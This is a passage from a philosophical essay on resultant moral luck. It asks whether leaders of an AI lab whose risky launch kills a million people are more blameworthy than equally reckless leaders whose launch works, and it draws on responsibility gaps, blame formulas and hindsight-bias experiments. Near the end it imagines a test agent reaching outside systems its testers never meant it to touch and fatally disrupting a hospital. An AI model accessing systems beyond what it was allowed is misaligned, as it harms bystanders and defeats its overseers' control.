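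Susan Wolf, a moral philosopher, describes an unnamed virtue, that of taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences, even consequences one isn't responsible for. She compares it to generosity, because someone with it gives more than justice requires. If one of B's leaders told the bereaved, "We did nothing that A's leaders didn't do," he would be right, on the view defended here. Wolf can explain why it would still be appalling to say, since instead of taking responsibility for the deaths, he would be defending his own record to people whose families he has killed.

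Michael Moore argues that once we admit, as Wolf does, that people who cause more harm should blame themselves more, we no longer have a good reason to deny moral luck. Darren Domsky objects that we not only want such people to blame themselves more but also judge them more blameworthy. Wolf's defenders can answer Moore by distinguishing self-blame from other ways of taking responsibility. A person can accept that she must answer for the deaths she caused without thinking that she is worse than someone who took the same risk and got lucky. Domsky's objection is harder to answer, since many people do seem to make the judgment he describes. Wolf's account can explain that judgment only if they have confused having more to answer for with being more blameworthy, and they may not accept that they have.

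A second difficulty is that generosity seems too weak for a disaster on this scale. We usually can't demand generosity, but the bereaved would surely be entitled to make demands on B's leaders. Trystan Goetze makes a stronger claim in *Mind the Gap* (2022), that people who design computer systems can be morally entangled with the harm their systems do. This means that their connection to the harm is close enough to require them to take responsibility for it, even if they aren't to blame.

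If something like this is right, B's company, its leaders and its researchers would all have duties after the disaster, whether or not anyone was at fault. The company should shut down every copy of the system, give investigators its test results and logs, and compensate the injured and the bereaved as far as it can. The leaders should explain publicly why they thought a one-in-ten risk was acceptable. Researchers who worked on the system may be the only people who can find out what went wrong, so they should help even if they argued against the launch.

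A's company would also have a duty to check whether its own system could fail in the same way, and to tell others what it learns. Someone who thinks A's leaders are equally blameworthy might add that their company should help pay compensation. If ten laboratories had each taken a one-in-ten risk and one had caused a disaster, for example, each could pay a tenth. Even if A's company helped to pay, its leaders couldn't make B's apology.

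### Harms for which nobody seems responsible

The deaths caused by B's system might also look like a responsibility gap, where an AI system causes harm but no person seems responsible, because the system isn't a moral agent and its makers couldn't predict or control what it did. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge volume on AI, argues that autonomous AI doesn't create them.

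Demirtas takes a different position in "AI Responsibility Gap: Not New, Inevitable, Unproblematic", another paper that Cyr and Flummer list. His argument that the gap is unproblematic depends on rejecting resultant moral luck. A gap seems troubling because a terrible harm seems to call for a great deal of blame that nobody deserves. But if results can't make anyone more blameworthy, the harm doesn't create any additional blame that we then fail to assign to someone.

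On this view, B's leaders can't defend themselves by saying that nobody could have predicted what the system would do. They knew before the launch that they couldn't predict it, and they put the chance of disaster at one in ten. If it was wrong to go ahead knowing this, they were blameworthy before anyone died. They couldn't foresee the particular flaw, but a drunk driver can't foresee which pedestrian he will hit either, and that doesn't excuse him. The leaders wouldn't be blameworthy on this view if they had had no reason to expect any danger.

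This removes the puzzle about missing blame, but it may not satisfy the victims. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the dispute over gaps partly to an older one about the importance of reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. If responsibility is largely about when resentment is appropriate, it will matter to the bereaved whether they can properly resent someone for the deaths, as well as for the risk. On Demirtas's view, they may resent the leaders for gambling with people's lives, but everyone whom A's leaders put at risk may resent those leaders for the same reason.

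### Luck in circumstances and character

The main objection to this argument is Nagel's worry that it proves too much, because it would also rule out blame that depends on luck in circumstances and character. A's and B's leaders didn't choose to be born at the right time to work on AI, or to have the upbringing that helped make them willing to take large risks.

Zimmerman accepts much of this and tries to show that something is left. In his example, George kills Henry, while Georg doesn't kill Henrik. Perhaps Georg was too timid, too thick-skinned to mind Henrik's insults, or too deaf to hear them. Zimmerman argues that if Georg would freely have killed Henrik without that trait, he is as blameworthy as George. Georg isn't responsible *for* anything, so the scope of his responsibility is zero, but the degree is the same as George's.

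Suppose an engineer who once failed to raise the money for an AI company now teaches mathematics, but would freely have launched B's system if she had been in charge of B. On Zimmerman's view she is as blameworthy as B's leaders, even though she has never put anyone in danger. So is anyone else who would freely have done the same, including people who have never thought about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that if Zimmerman is right, we are all blameworthy and praiseworthy in ways we have never imagined.

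The view is consistent, but it relies heavily on facts about what people would have done. There may be no such fact about the engineer. Running a company for ten years would have changed her, and it is unclear which of the many possible versions of her we should judge. Nathan Hanna raises a different problem with the example of Jenny, who lives in an isolated utopia and has never had to develop the traits that would help her resist tyranny. She would collaborate in conditions like those of Nazi Germany. Hanna thinks she is less culpable than a real collaborator, which seems right.

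Even Zimmerman concedes that luck may have some role that can't be removed. If a trait is essential to who Georg is, it makes no sense to ask what *he* would have done without it. Georg may then escape blame because of a trait he never chose.

Most philosophers who reject resultant moral luck accept that other kinds are possible. *Drawing a Line* (Demirtas, 2025) describes this combination as the most popular position in the debate and argues that it is stable, because other kinds of luck can affect what makes a person morally responsible, but the results of an action can't. For example, a leader's circumstances and character help determine what she decides and why, but if a million people die as a result, their deaths can't make her decision any greedier or more careless.

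It isn't obvious where results begin, though. B's flaw was already in the system when its leaders decided to launch, so someone could say that they were unlucky in their circumstances, since A's leaders were deciding about a sound system. If we counted only what happens after the decision as results, the luck that separates A from B would wrongly count as luck in circumstances. Demirtas's test seems to handle this better. The flaw had no effect on the leaders' evidence, motives or reasoning, so we can treat it as we treat results, even though it existed before the launch.

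Robert Hartman argues against any such line with an example of three people who each plan a murder and have one chance to shoot. The first sneezes and can't pull the trigger, the second fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and the third kills her target. Hartman thinks luck in circumstances makes the first less blameworthy than the second. The second and third are alike in much the same way as the first and second, which is some evidence that the second is less blameworthy than the third.

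The weak point is the first comparison. Suppose the leaders of a third laboratory, C, decide to launch a system as dangerous as A's, but a power cut stops them a minute beforehand. It seems reasonable to blame them as much as A's leaders, because they had already made the decision. If so, Hartman's analogy loses the comparison it starts from. Circumstances seem to matter more when we compare a Nazi collaborator with someone who would have become one if his employer hadn't sent him to Argentina in 1929. But the man in Argentina never planned to do anything wrong, so he and the collaborator are much less like two people who both fire a gun.

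Eduardo Rivera-López defends the line between circumstantial and resultant luck on different grounds. He thinks we should accept moral luck where we need it to hold people responsible at all. We need it for circumstances, because people always choose within some set of circumstances, but we can hold people responsible without letting results affect the blame. Hartman replies that this begs the question unless we have a reason to accept only the luck we need. Hartman has a point, since resultant moral luck could exist even if we could do without it.

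Swenson offers a way to accept luck in circumstances without calling it unfair. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, Alice comes across a drowning child and rescues him, while Claire takes a similar walk and meets nobody. Suppose Alice had a 90% chance of completing the rescue and earning 10 units of praise, and a 10% chance of failing and earning 90 units of blame. Her expected score was 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as Claire's. Alice deserved praise because of what she freely did, so Claire has no grounds for complaint.

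Equal expected scores alone wouldn't rule out resultant moral luck. A's and B's leaders also had the same expected blame before they launched, even if a disaster adds to blame. Unlike in Alice's case, though, A's and B's leaders made the same choice, and a hidden flaw determined who got the worse score. That gives someone who cares about fairness a reason to treat results differently from circumstances, as long as our own choices really do determine what we deserve in the circumstances we get.

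### Whether to blame A more or B less

Even if both groups deserve the same blame, we still have to decide how much. Suppose each launch had a 5% chance of killing a million people instead of a 10% chance. The expected toll of each would be 50,000 deaths instead of 100,000. If A's system still works and B's still kills a million people, the leaders of both should deserve less blame than in the original example, other things being equal, even though B's disaster is just as bad.

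Someone who hears the news might rate the blame deserved by B's leaders at 100 and by A's at 10, on some rough scale. If results make no difference, at least one of those ratings is wrong. She could raise A's to 100, lower B's to 10, or choose another number for both, and the Control Principle doesn't determine which of these is right. Averaging her ratings, weighted by the odds, wouldn't help either. It would give 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5, and she has no reason to expect the average of two unreliable ratings to be correct.

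She would do better to ask how she would have judged the leaders the night before the launches, had she known everything they knew. Her answer should depend on why they took the risk and what else they could have done. Suppose waiting a year for better tests would have reduced the risk from 5% to 1%, preventing 40,000 expected deaths. If the leaders expected the system's medicines to save only 10,000 people during that year, they couldn't justify the launch even by their own arithmetic. In that case, she should blame A's leaders about as severely as she was inclined to blame B's.

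Suppose instead that waiting wouldn't have made the system safer, and that B's leaders had excellent evidence that a rival was about to launch a system with a 30% risk and that only their own launch could prevent the rival's. Then she should probably blame them far less than she was inclined to after the disaster, and perhaps not at all.

She might also have practical reasons to express less blame than A's leaders deserve. Henning Jensen argues that two equally negligent drivers can be equally culpable even if we should go easier on the one who hits nobody. Everyone takes some risks, and if we blamed people for all of them, we would demand so much care that nobody could function. But this is a reason to be lenient about risks that people can hardly avoid in ordinary life. Very few people have to decide whether to impose an expected 50,000 deaths on strangers, and the rest of us could function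 well if we blamed those who did it without a good reason.

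## The case that results change blameworthiness

Most people would probably blame B's leaders more than A's, but that alone doesn't show that B's leaders deserve more blame. People may be treating the disaster as evidence of carelessness, or confusing agent-regret with guilt. Anyone who believes in resultant moral luck needs an argument that the harsher reaction is correct.

### Guilt and resentment as evidence

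Michael Moore, a philosopher of criminal law, bases his argument on our emotions. We resent people who succeed in causing harm more than people who don't, and we feel guiltier when we cause harm ourselves. When we face a decision, we also feel that its consequences will affect the moral quality of our choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore thinks the best explanation of these feelings is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy.

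This argument is strong only if the rival explanations are weak, and for resentment they aren't. Talbert (2024), in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes*, imagines a family who believe that an army officer, Jane, let their son die for an objectionable reason. They then learn that he survived. Their resentment will probably fade, although Jane's reasons were just as bad as before. Talbert concludes that she may now be receiving less blame than she deserves. A death draws attention to the person who caused it and mixes grief with the anger, so we would expect more resentment after a death even if results didn't affect blameworthiness.

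Guilt is harder for defenders of equal blame to explain. Lamond points out in *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck* that if B's leaders are no more blameworthy than A's, they have no reason to feel guiltier. They can still feel agent-regret, but so can a lorry driver who was entirely without fault, and it seems wrong that this is all B's leaders should feel beyond what A's leaders feel. A defender can answer that equal guilt seems too little for B's leaders only because A's leaders feel too little themselves, celebrating a gamble they should feel terrible about.

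Lamond also describes an odd thought that equal blame would allow one of B's leaders the night before a launch. She could console herself that if people die, she'll be no more blameworthy than she already is for risking their lives. This sounds callous, but the thought should give her little comfort, because on her own view she is already as blameworthy as she would be after killing a million people. A leader who thinks results matter has more to console her, since she has a nine-in-ten chance of deserving less blame.

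Moore has a separate answer to the Control Principle. When we call something luck, he says, we usually mean it was far from normal, as when a freak gust of wind deflects a bullet. A gunman who fires in ordinary weather and hits his target isn't lucky in this sense, and he controls the killing in the ordinary sense of "control". B's disaster wasn't a freak event either, because its leaders had put the chance of one at about one in ten. This may show that B's leaders are responsible for the deaths, but throwing a six is also normal, and the thrower doesn't control the number. Similarly, B's leaders had no more control than A's over which system contained the flaw.

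### How a death could add to the blame

Even people who trust their feelings of guilt should want to know *how* the deaths make B's leaders more blameworthy. Steven Sverdlik argued in 1988 that it isn't obvious how a believer in resultant luck could answer this question.

Talbert thinks there is no case that results change blameworthiness, because of what blame is. He holds that to blame someone is to resent her, and that resentment is appropriate only when she has failed to show other people the regard she owes them. If a man injures me out of malice, his malice and his aim are what offend me morally. The injury is unwelcome, but it isn't a further failure of regard. The leaders of A and B showed the same regard, or lack of it, for the people they put at risk.

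John Greco and Robert Hartman respond by distinguishing a person's moral worth from her moral record. They accept that a drunk driver who kills someone is no worse a person than an identical driver who gets home safely, but they think she is more blameworthy because her record includes a death. Talbert replies that this doesn't explain why a worse record should make more resentment appropriate.

Gerald Lang tries to explain how results could change blameworthiness with a case in which Akira and Dylan each want to harm strangers. Each chooses at random between two buttons, knowing that either will injure somebody. Dylan's button kills ten people, and Akira's breaks one person's arm. Lang argues that the results determine, after the event, how bad each intention was, so Dylan's was worse.

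If true, this would answer Talbert, because a worse intention could be a worse failure of regard. Talbert grants that Dylan's intention was more regrettable, but not that it showed more contempt for anyone, and he seems right. If Lang's reasoning applied to the laboratories, a flaw that nobody knew about would make B's leaders more callous than A's when they decided, which is very hard to believe. Believers in resultant luck may do better to say that we blame people for what they have done as well as for their attitudes, and that B's leaders have done something worse. But this is close to restating the view they are trying to defend.

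### Being answerable for more than we control

Margaret Urban Walker asks what life would be like if the Control Principle were true. People would then be "pure" agents, responsible only for what they controlled, and she thinks we couldn't depend on them. We don't control a friend's illness or how much help he will need, but a dependable person helps anyway. Real people accept that their "responsibilities outrun control", and much of the work of caring for people and repairing damage gets done only because they do. If the leader of an AI company helped after a disaster only to the extent that she could have prevented it, she would leave most of that work to others.

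That isn't a strong argument, because people who deny moral luck don't have to behave like pure agents. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, they can still think that everyone has a duty to minimise the risk of harm and to develop qualities that will help in whatever circumstances arise. *Responsibility beyond Control* distinguishes having a responsibility for what happens next from taking one on, and argues that people can take on responsibility for things beyond their control. Firefighters, for example, take on responsibility for fires they didn't start.

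Walker's argument also doesn't separate A's leaders from B's. If B's system were still causing damage, A's researchers might be among the few people who understood it well enough to help, and we would expect them to help even though they had killed nobody. What we can expect of people after a disaster depends partly on what they can do, so it is a poor guide to how much blame they deserve for what has already happened.

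### Whether resultant luck is especially unfair

Philosophers who reject moral luck only in results often say it would be unfair for B's leaders to deserve more blame than A's. Hartman argues in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality* that nobody can consistently appeal to fairness to reject moral luck only in results.

Hartman compares several people who might drive home drunk from a party. Killer drives drunk, swerves onto the kerb and kills a pedestrian. Merely Reckless drives drunk and swerves the same way, but nobody is there. Works Tonight would have driven drunk too, but her employer called her in and she missed the party. Scarred Childhood never drives drunk because a drunk driver killed her father, but she would have driven drunk if he had lived. If fairness meant that luck could never affect blame, all of them would be equally blameworthy. Hartman thinks it would also mean that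 nobody could be blameworthy for anything, because only a person who had created herself out of nothing would have a character free of luck.

Anyone who wants to keep blame therefore has to accept a weaker standard of fairness. Hartman suggests that what we blame someone for must depend at least partly on her free action or omission, and that she must have had a fair opportunity to avoid it. Merely Reckless meets both requirements for driving drunk. Works Tonight doesn't, which is why it seems fair to blame her less. But Killer meets both requirements for the death. The death depended on her choice to drive, she could have arranged another way home, and she could have foreseen that a drunk driver might kill someone.

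The same is true of B's leaders, who had put the chance of disaster at one in ten and could have left their system switched off. Hartman adds that results are in one way fairer than circumstances, because we often can't choose which moral tests we face, but we can avoid the risk of bad results by not doing things that foreseeably lead to them. He also doubts that praise and blame come in amounts precise enough for calculations like Swenson's, which gave Alice and Claire equal expected scores.

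Both of Hartman's requirements are necessary conditions for blame. If Killer meets them for a death, blaming her for it needn't be unfair, but it doesn't follow that the death makes her more blameworthy. Hartman says his conclusion is weaker than Moore's, because he argues only that fairness gives no reason to accept some kinds of luck and reject others.

A defender of equal blame could still object that Killer and Merely Reckless had the same opportunity and misused it in the same way, which isn't true of Merely Reckless and Works Tonight. That difference has some force but no longer looks decisive, since we don't usually think people can complain about the foreseeable results of a risk they chose to take. The case for equal blame would be more secure if it rested on Talbert's account of blame or on Demirtas's claim that results can't affect what makes a person responsible, since neither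 relies on fairness.

### Killing and endangering

Criminal law provides a more direct argument. Killing someone is a worse wrong than endangering their life, because the victim dies. Committing a worse wrong is usually more blameworthy. So if the leaders of both laboratories acted recklessly, B's leaders should be more blameworthy, because they killed people and A's leaders only endangered people.

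Andrew Simester, the legal theorist whose book Lamond discusses, accepts the first step. He thinks courts should convict a killer of killing, so that the name of the crime reflects what happened. But he thinks the killer is no more blameworthy than someone who took the same risk without harming anyone, because her blameworthiness depends only on how badly she responded to the reasons against acting. Simester points out that a poisoner who repents while the poison is still working is still guilty of murder. Lamond replies that this example shows only that a later change of heart doesn't matter, and leaves open whether the death does.

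It is tempting to say that B's leaders committed two wrongs, endangering people and killing them, while A's leaders committed one. Lamond rejects this as double-counting. We don't blame a murderer separately for killing his victim, injuring him and using force against him, because the lesser wrongs are part of the killing. His own argument is about what a reckless person knowingly accepts. Applied to B, it runs roughly as follows:

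1. The leaders have a duty not to kill people, and therefore a duty not to launch a system that creates an unreasonable risk of killing them.
2. Killing people is a more serious wrong than putting them at risk.
3. The leaders know this and launch the system anyway, without any justification or excuse.
4. If people die, the leaders will be culpable for killing them.
5. By launching, the leaders willingly run the risk of committing the more serious wrong, so they are more blameworthy if they turn out to have committed it.

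Michael Otsuka defends a similar view with a distinction from debates about economic equality. Brute luck happens to people, while option luck is the outcome of a gamble they could have declined. Otsuka thinks that people can be blameworthy only if they could have avoided blame altogether, but that someone who freely takes a bad risk can deserve more blame if it ends in harm. A careful driver who hits a dog has bad brute luck and deserves no blame. If a reckless driver hits the dog, she has bad option luck, and its owner can reasonably resent her more than if she had missed.

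These arguments are the best answer to the complaint that B's leaders are at the mercy of chance, since they chose to take the chance. But A's leaders took the same chance. If deaths do add to blame, B's leaders can't object that they had no warning. Step 5 assumes that deaths add to blame, which is a separate question. Someone who agrees with Simester can accept the first four steps and say that the leaders risked being culpable for *more*, but did not risk being more culpable.

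Lamond's conclusion applies most clearly to people who know they are taking an unjustified risk. If B's leaders were justified in launching, step 3 is false and the argument gives no reason to blame them more after the disaster. The same goes for a leader who saw no danger, since she didn't knowingly accept any risk.

### Multiplying fault by harm

If results do matter, we need some idea of how much. Nagel observed that in cases of negligence and attempted crime, overall culpability seems to correspond to "the product of mental or intentional fault and the seriousness of the outcome". As a formula, with *F* for the fault and *H* for the harm, this would be:

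blame = *F* × *H*

This can't be literally right. If *H* is zero, the blame is zero however large *F* is, so A's leaders would deserve no blame even if they had launched their system out of pure greed. A would-be murderer who missed would be blameless too. Nagel can't have meant this, because he says that a driver who neglects his brakes and hits nobody should blame himself slightly. The formula needs a baseline for the fault:

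blame = *F* × (1 + *k* × *H*)

Here *k* measures how much results matter. Someone who does no harm now deserves blame equal to *F*, and a faultless lorry driver deserves none, because his *F* is zero. If *k* is zero, results make no difference, which is Simester's and Talbert's view. Believers in resultant luck think *k* is greater than zero.

They also have to say how *H* grows. Suppose *H* is the number of deaths and *k* is 1. A technician at B who carelessly left one minor test out of a report, and so helped to cause the disaster, might have a fault of 0.001. Her blame would be 0.001 × 1,000,001, or about 1,000. A man who tried to murder his neighbour and missed might have a fault of 10, and his blame would also be 10. The technician would be a hundred times as blameworthy as the would-be murderer, which is absurd.

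A natural solution is to cap *H*, so that it runs from 0 for no harm to 1 for the worst disasters. If *k* is still 1, a disaster can at most double the blame. With a fault of 10, A's leaders would deserve 10 and B's leaders 20, while the technician would deserve 0.002. These numbers are much more plausible. But if a million deaths already bring *H* close to 1, raising the toll to ten million would add almost no blame, even though *H* was included because worse harm seemed to deserve more blame.

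Another problem with multiplying is that it counts the same people twice. *F* already reflects the size of the possible disaster, because a one-in-ten risk of killing a million people is a far worse gamble than a one-in-ten risk of killing one. The formula then multiplies *F* by a number that depends on the deaths. A believer in resultant luck can say that the million people count once because the leaders risked their lives and once because the leaders killed them. This answer is coherent but uncomfortably close to the double-counting that Lamond warned against.

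### Whether success can turn blame into praise

A leader who hopes that success will vindicate her needs the result to turn blame into praise. A low value of *H* isn't enough, because if her launch was reckless, the formula still gives her blame equal to *F* when nobody dies. Nagel thought results could turn blame into praise in some decisions under uncertainty, where the overall judgment seems to shift between negative and positive depending on the outcome. He admitted that such cases don't fit the product of fault and harm very well.

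Good results fit the formula worse than he suggests. Suppose we let *H* be negative when a launch does good, and A's system cures so many people that *H* is −3. With *k* at 1 and a fault of 10, A's leaders would get 10 × (1 − 3) = −20, which we could read as 20 units of praise. If they had been half as reckless, with a fault of 5, they would get only 10 units, so under this formula they would earn more praise by taking less care.

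We could instead subtract credit for the benefits from blame for the fault. A's leaders might then have 10 units of blame and 30 of credit, leaving them with 20 units of praise. This no longer rewards recklessness, but it lets the cures make up for gambling with other people's lives. Williams's trustee gambled with the children's money and won, but she couldn't excuse the gamble by pointing to the gains.

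Lamond's examples suggest when good results can matter. Diane gives a charity a painting valued at $5,000. An expert has attributed it to a more important artist, so she reasonably believes it may be worth $50,000. She seems to deserve more praise if it sells for $50,000 than if it sells for $5,000. David gives his sick grandmother pills he thinks will either kill her or cure her, hoping they will kill her. They cure her, and he deserves no credit. Lamond adds that even if David had hoped for a cure, he might still be blameworthy for taking an unreasonable risk with her life, although he would be more blameworthy if she died.

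The last version of David most resembles a builder with good intentions. His luck may reduce the blame, but it doesn't make handing over the pills admirable, whereas Diane's gift was already a good thing to do. This fits Lamond's view that, for believers in resultant luck, outcomes aggravate blameworthiness but don't establish it.

The same reading can fit revolutions, which seem to be the best evidence for a complete reversal. According to Nagel, Washington's attempt would have been noble even in defeat, so victory didn't need to turn anything bad into something good. If we think the Decembrists would have been heroes had they won, that may be because we already think their rebellion against the tsar was admirable. A leader who was justified in launching might likewise deserve more praise if her system cures people. If she wasn't justified, resultant luck can at most make her less blameworthy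 than she would have been after a disaster. We could still admire her researchers for inventing the cures.

### Two assassins and a hundred

AI systems have many builders, so believers in resultant luck must also say how much of a disaster to attribute to each builder. The philosopher Sara Bernstein compares two murders. In *Victim*, two assassins shoot a man, and either shot would have killed him. In *Hardy Victim*, the man is tougher, and it takes both shots to kill him. Bernstein proposes that a person's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to how much she contributed to causing it. On this view, comparing the assassins' responsibility requires deciding whether each contributed more in *Victim* or in *Hardy Victim*.

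Which assassins contributed more depends on what causation is. On one theory, a cause transfers energy to its effect. Each assassin in *Victim* supplied enough energy to kill, while each assassin in *Hardy Victim* supplied only part of what was needed, so the assassins in *Victim* contributed more. On another theory, a cause's contribution depends on what would have happened without it. If either assassin in *Hardy Victim* had not fired, the man would have lived, but in *Victim* he would have died anyway. On this theory, the assassins in *Hardy Victim* contributed more.

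Bernstein supports the second ranking with a case in which 100 assassins press buttons, any one of which is enough to kill the victim. She expects readers to feel that each assassin is less responsible because there are so many. Carolina Sartorio, another philosopher of causation, draws the opposite conclusion from similar cases. She thinks that if three people must all press their buttons to set off an explosion, each is significantly less responsible than one person who sets it off alone, but that if any one of the three buttons would have been enough, each is as responsible as the lone bomber. Sartorio has since expressed doubts about whether causation comes in degrees.

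Talbert objects that we can know how blameworthy the assassins are without deciding between the two theories of causation. Suppose we know everything about their motives, intentions and attitude to their work, but can't decide which theory is right. It would be strange to put off judging them until we could. If we then changed our minds about causation, we would have learned nothing that made either pair look better or worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia infers that if someone's causal contribution to an outcome makes no difference to her blameworthiness, the outcome doesn't either, because it could affect her blameworthiness only through her causal connection to it.

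Bernstein's critics don't all have to go that far. Alex Kaiserman argues that contributors don't divide responsibility for an outcome among themselves. A believer in resultant luck could agree and say that each assassin who helped cause the death deserves the full extra blame for it. Each killer would then be equally blameworthy in *Victim*, in *Hardy Victim*, and in a murder by 100 people.

This reply still requires us to know who caused the death, and that can be just as puzzling. In another of Bernstein's cases, Billy secretly replaces the water in a traveller's canteen with a poison that kills by dehydration. Suzy, who also wants the traveller dead, steals the canteen in the desert, and he dies of thirst. He never drank Billy's poison, and Suzy only took away something that would have killed him sooner. Talbert changes the case so that the poison would have worked slightly more slowly,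 and Suzy's theft hastens the death by a few seconds. It now seems clearer that she caused it. But it isn't plausible that Suzy deserves more blame because Billy chose a slower poison.

This is the most persuasive argument against resultant luck, although it isn't conclusive. Someone who believes in resultant luck could reply that we know Billy and Suzy are both *very* blameworthy, but not exactly how blameworthy, and that the exact degree depends on who caused the death. But she can't easily explain why the exact degree should seem so unimportant.

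### Five laboratories

Suppose five laboratories, whose leaders have the same evidence and motives, each launch an AI system with an independent one-in-ten risk of killing a million people. One system causes this disaster, and the other four work perfectly. If results affect blameworthiness, the leaders of the laboratory that caused the disaster are more blameworthy than the others. Otherwise, all the leaders are equally blameworthy.

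Suppose nobody can tell which system caused the disaster. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, who reject resultant luck, describe a similar case. Twenty people who want to join a gang each fire one shot at a captive from a rifle loaded with nineteen blanks and one live round. The captive dies, and nobody knows who killed him. Alexander and Ferzan think all twenty are equally blameworthy.

Lamond agrees that all twenty are equally blameworthy, but he thinks a believer in resultant luck can explain why. They joined an enterprise that was practically certain to kill the captive, so they are all responsible for his death. This explanation is harder to apply to the laboratories, because their leaders made no agreement and there was a 59% chance that nobody would die. It fits better if each laboratory hurried because the others did. The leaders of the four lucky laboratories might then share responsibility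 for the fifth one's disaster, because they helped make its launch less safe.

In a different version, the disaster results from interactions among the systems. The leaders are like the assassins in *Hardy Victim* if all five systems were needed to cause it, and like those in *Victim* if any one would have been enough. Bernstein's principle would make each group's share depend on which of these was true, and on the correct theory of causation. If the share shrinks as contributors are added, a sixth launch could reduce it from a fifth to a sixth. A leader would then deserve less blame because a company she had never heard of had also been reckless. Counting each group as fully responsible avoids this result, and seems the better choice for anyone who thinks the deaths add to the blame.

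### One engineer among thousands

Dividing responsibility works even less well inside a company. Suppose 4,000 engineers worked on B's system. If they shared the million deaths equally, each would be responsible for 250. If the company had hired twice as many people to do the same work, the figure would fall to 125, so a company could make each engineer less blameworthy by overstaffing.

We would excuse an engineer too easily if we judged her by what would have happened without her. If she had resigned, the company would probably have replaced her and launched the system anyway, so she could say that her work made no difference. Each of the 100 assassins could say the same about his button, but we would still think that every one of them had tried to kill a man and deserved severe blame.

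It makes more sense to ask what the engineer knew and what she did about it. One engineer may have designed the screen where users type their questions, reasonably trusting assurances that the system was safe. Another may have seen the one-in-ten estimate, thought the risk was far too high, and kept quiet to protect her bonus. The leaders who gave the order had more information and more power to stop the launch than either engineer. These differences affect *F*, so people who disagree about whether results change blame can still agree that they matter. If the first engineer's fault is close to zero, so is her blame, even with the highest possible *H*.

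Causation may still affect who should pay compensation. Talbert thinks that if one person's malice led to an injury and another's didn't, it is reasonable to make the first compensate the victim, even if luck alone determined which of them caused it. An engineer whose code contained the fatal flaw might owe more than a colleague whose equally careless code did no damage, without being any more blameworthy.

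### When a safety test causes the harm

The dispute would also affect how we judge smaller accidents. AI companies test agents, systems that can carry out long computer tasks by themselves, and an agent may access outside systems that the testers never meant it to touch. In an imaginary case, one company relies on a contractor's reasonable assurance that its test network is sealed. The assurance is false, and the agent disrupts a hospital's computers, which fatally delays a patient's operation. A second company ignores two written warnings that its network is open. Its agent reaches an unused server and does no damage. The first company faces public hearings, while the second receives only brief coverage in the trade press.

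Suppose the fault of the managers in charge of the test is 2 at the first company and 10 at the second, and that the patient's death doubles the blame. The first company's managers would then deserve 4 and the second company's 10, so even someone who believes in resultant luck should think the public has blamed the wrong managers more. To disagree, she would have to think the death multiplied the blame by more than five.

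She would disagree with Simester and Talbert about a third company, whose managers relied on the same contractor for the same good reasons but whose agent reached only an unused server. Simester and Talbert would say these managers are exactly as blameworthy as those whose agent killed the patient. Using the same numbers, she would say they are half as blameworthy.

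## How people judge decisions once they know the result

Arguments for resultant moral luck often begin with the claim that most people blame someone who causes a disaster more than someone who takes the same risk and causes no harm. Experiments support this claim when each participant reads about only one of the two people. When participants compare the two directly, most rate them as equally blameworthy.

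### How the outcome changes the apparent odds

One reason people judge B's leaders harshly could be hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was once you know it. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) tested students at two Israeli universities. The students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Some read only the passage. The others also read a final sentence that gave one of the four outcomes as the true one. Different groups were given different outcomes, so most of these sentences were false.

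Students who didn't know the ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with four different events. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher average probability if they thought it had happened, and the average increase was 10.8 percentage points. The ending also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. This fact seemed much more relevant to students who believed the British had won than to those who believed the Gurkhas had.

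Asking people to ignore the ending hardly helped. When Fischhoff told 80 other students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, the average increase was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of people who didn't know the ending. Knowing it themselves raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

In the first experiment, reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it. If news of B's disaster did the same, a one-in-ten risk (odds of 1 to 9) would look like odds of 2 to 9, or about 18%. The launch's expected death toll would then seem to have been about 180,000 instead of 100,000, and people would blame B's leaders for taking a greater risk than they took. The distortion could be larger for a disaster that had seemed very unlikely, because Fischhoff found the largest increases for the least expected outcomes.

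FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments and two failures. In 2021 Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. (Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failure, by Pinto in 2024, also examined depressive symptoms, so the two may not be independent. The doubling of the odds is therefore better read as an illustration than a forecast of how people would react to B.

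### Rating a decision by its result

People who judge the odds correctly can still show outcome bias, which means rating the quality of a decision by its result despite knowing what the decider knew. Someone with hindsight bias might say that an operation must have been riskier than the surgeon thought, while someone with outcome bias might accept the surgeon's estimate of the risk and still think worse of her decision because the patient died.

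*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether a decision's result affects how people rate it when they also know the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Twenty undergraduates rated the thinking behind this and 14 similar decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating for the physician's thinking was 0.85 if the man lived and −0.05 if he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

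Participants might still have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey tried gambles in which that was hardly possible. In one, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300 on a fair roulette wheel. Forty students rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. When he gambled, the average rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The wheel affected their ratings even when he took the $200, which averaged 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. If people judge AI builders in the same way, they may think less of a leader who cancelled a dangerous launch after a rival's equally dangerous launch goes well.

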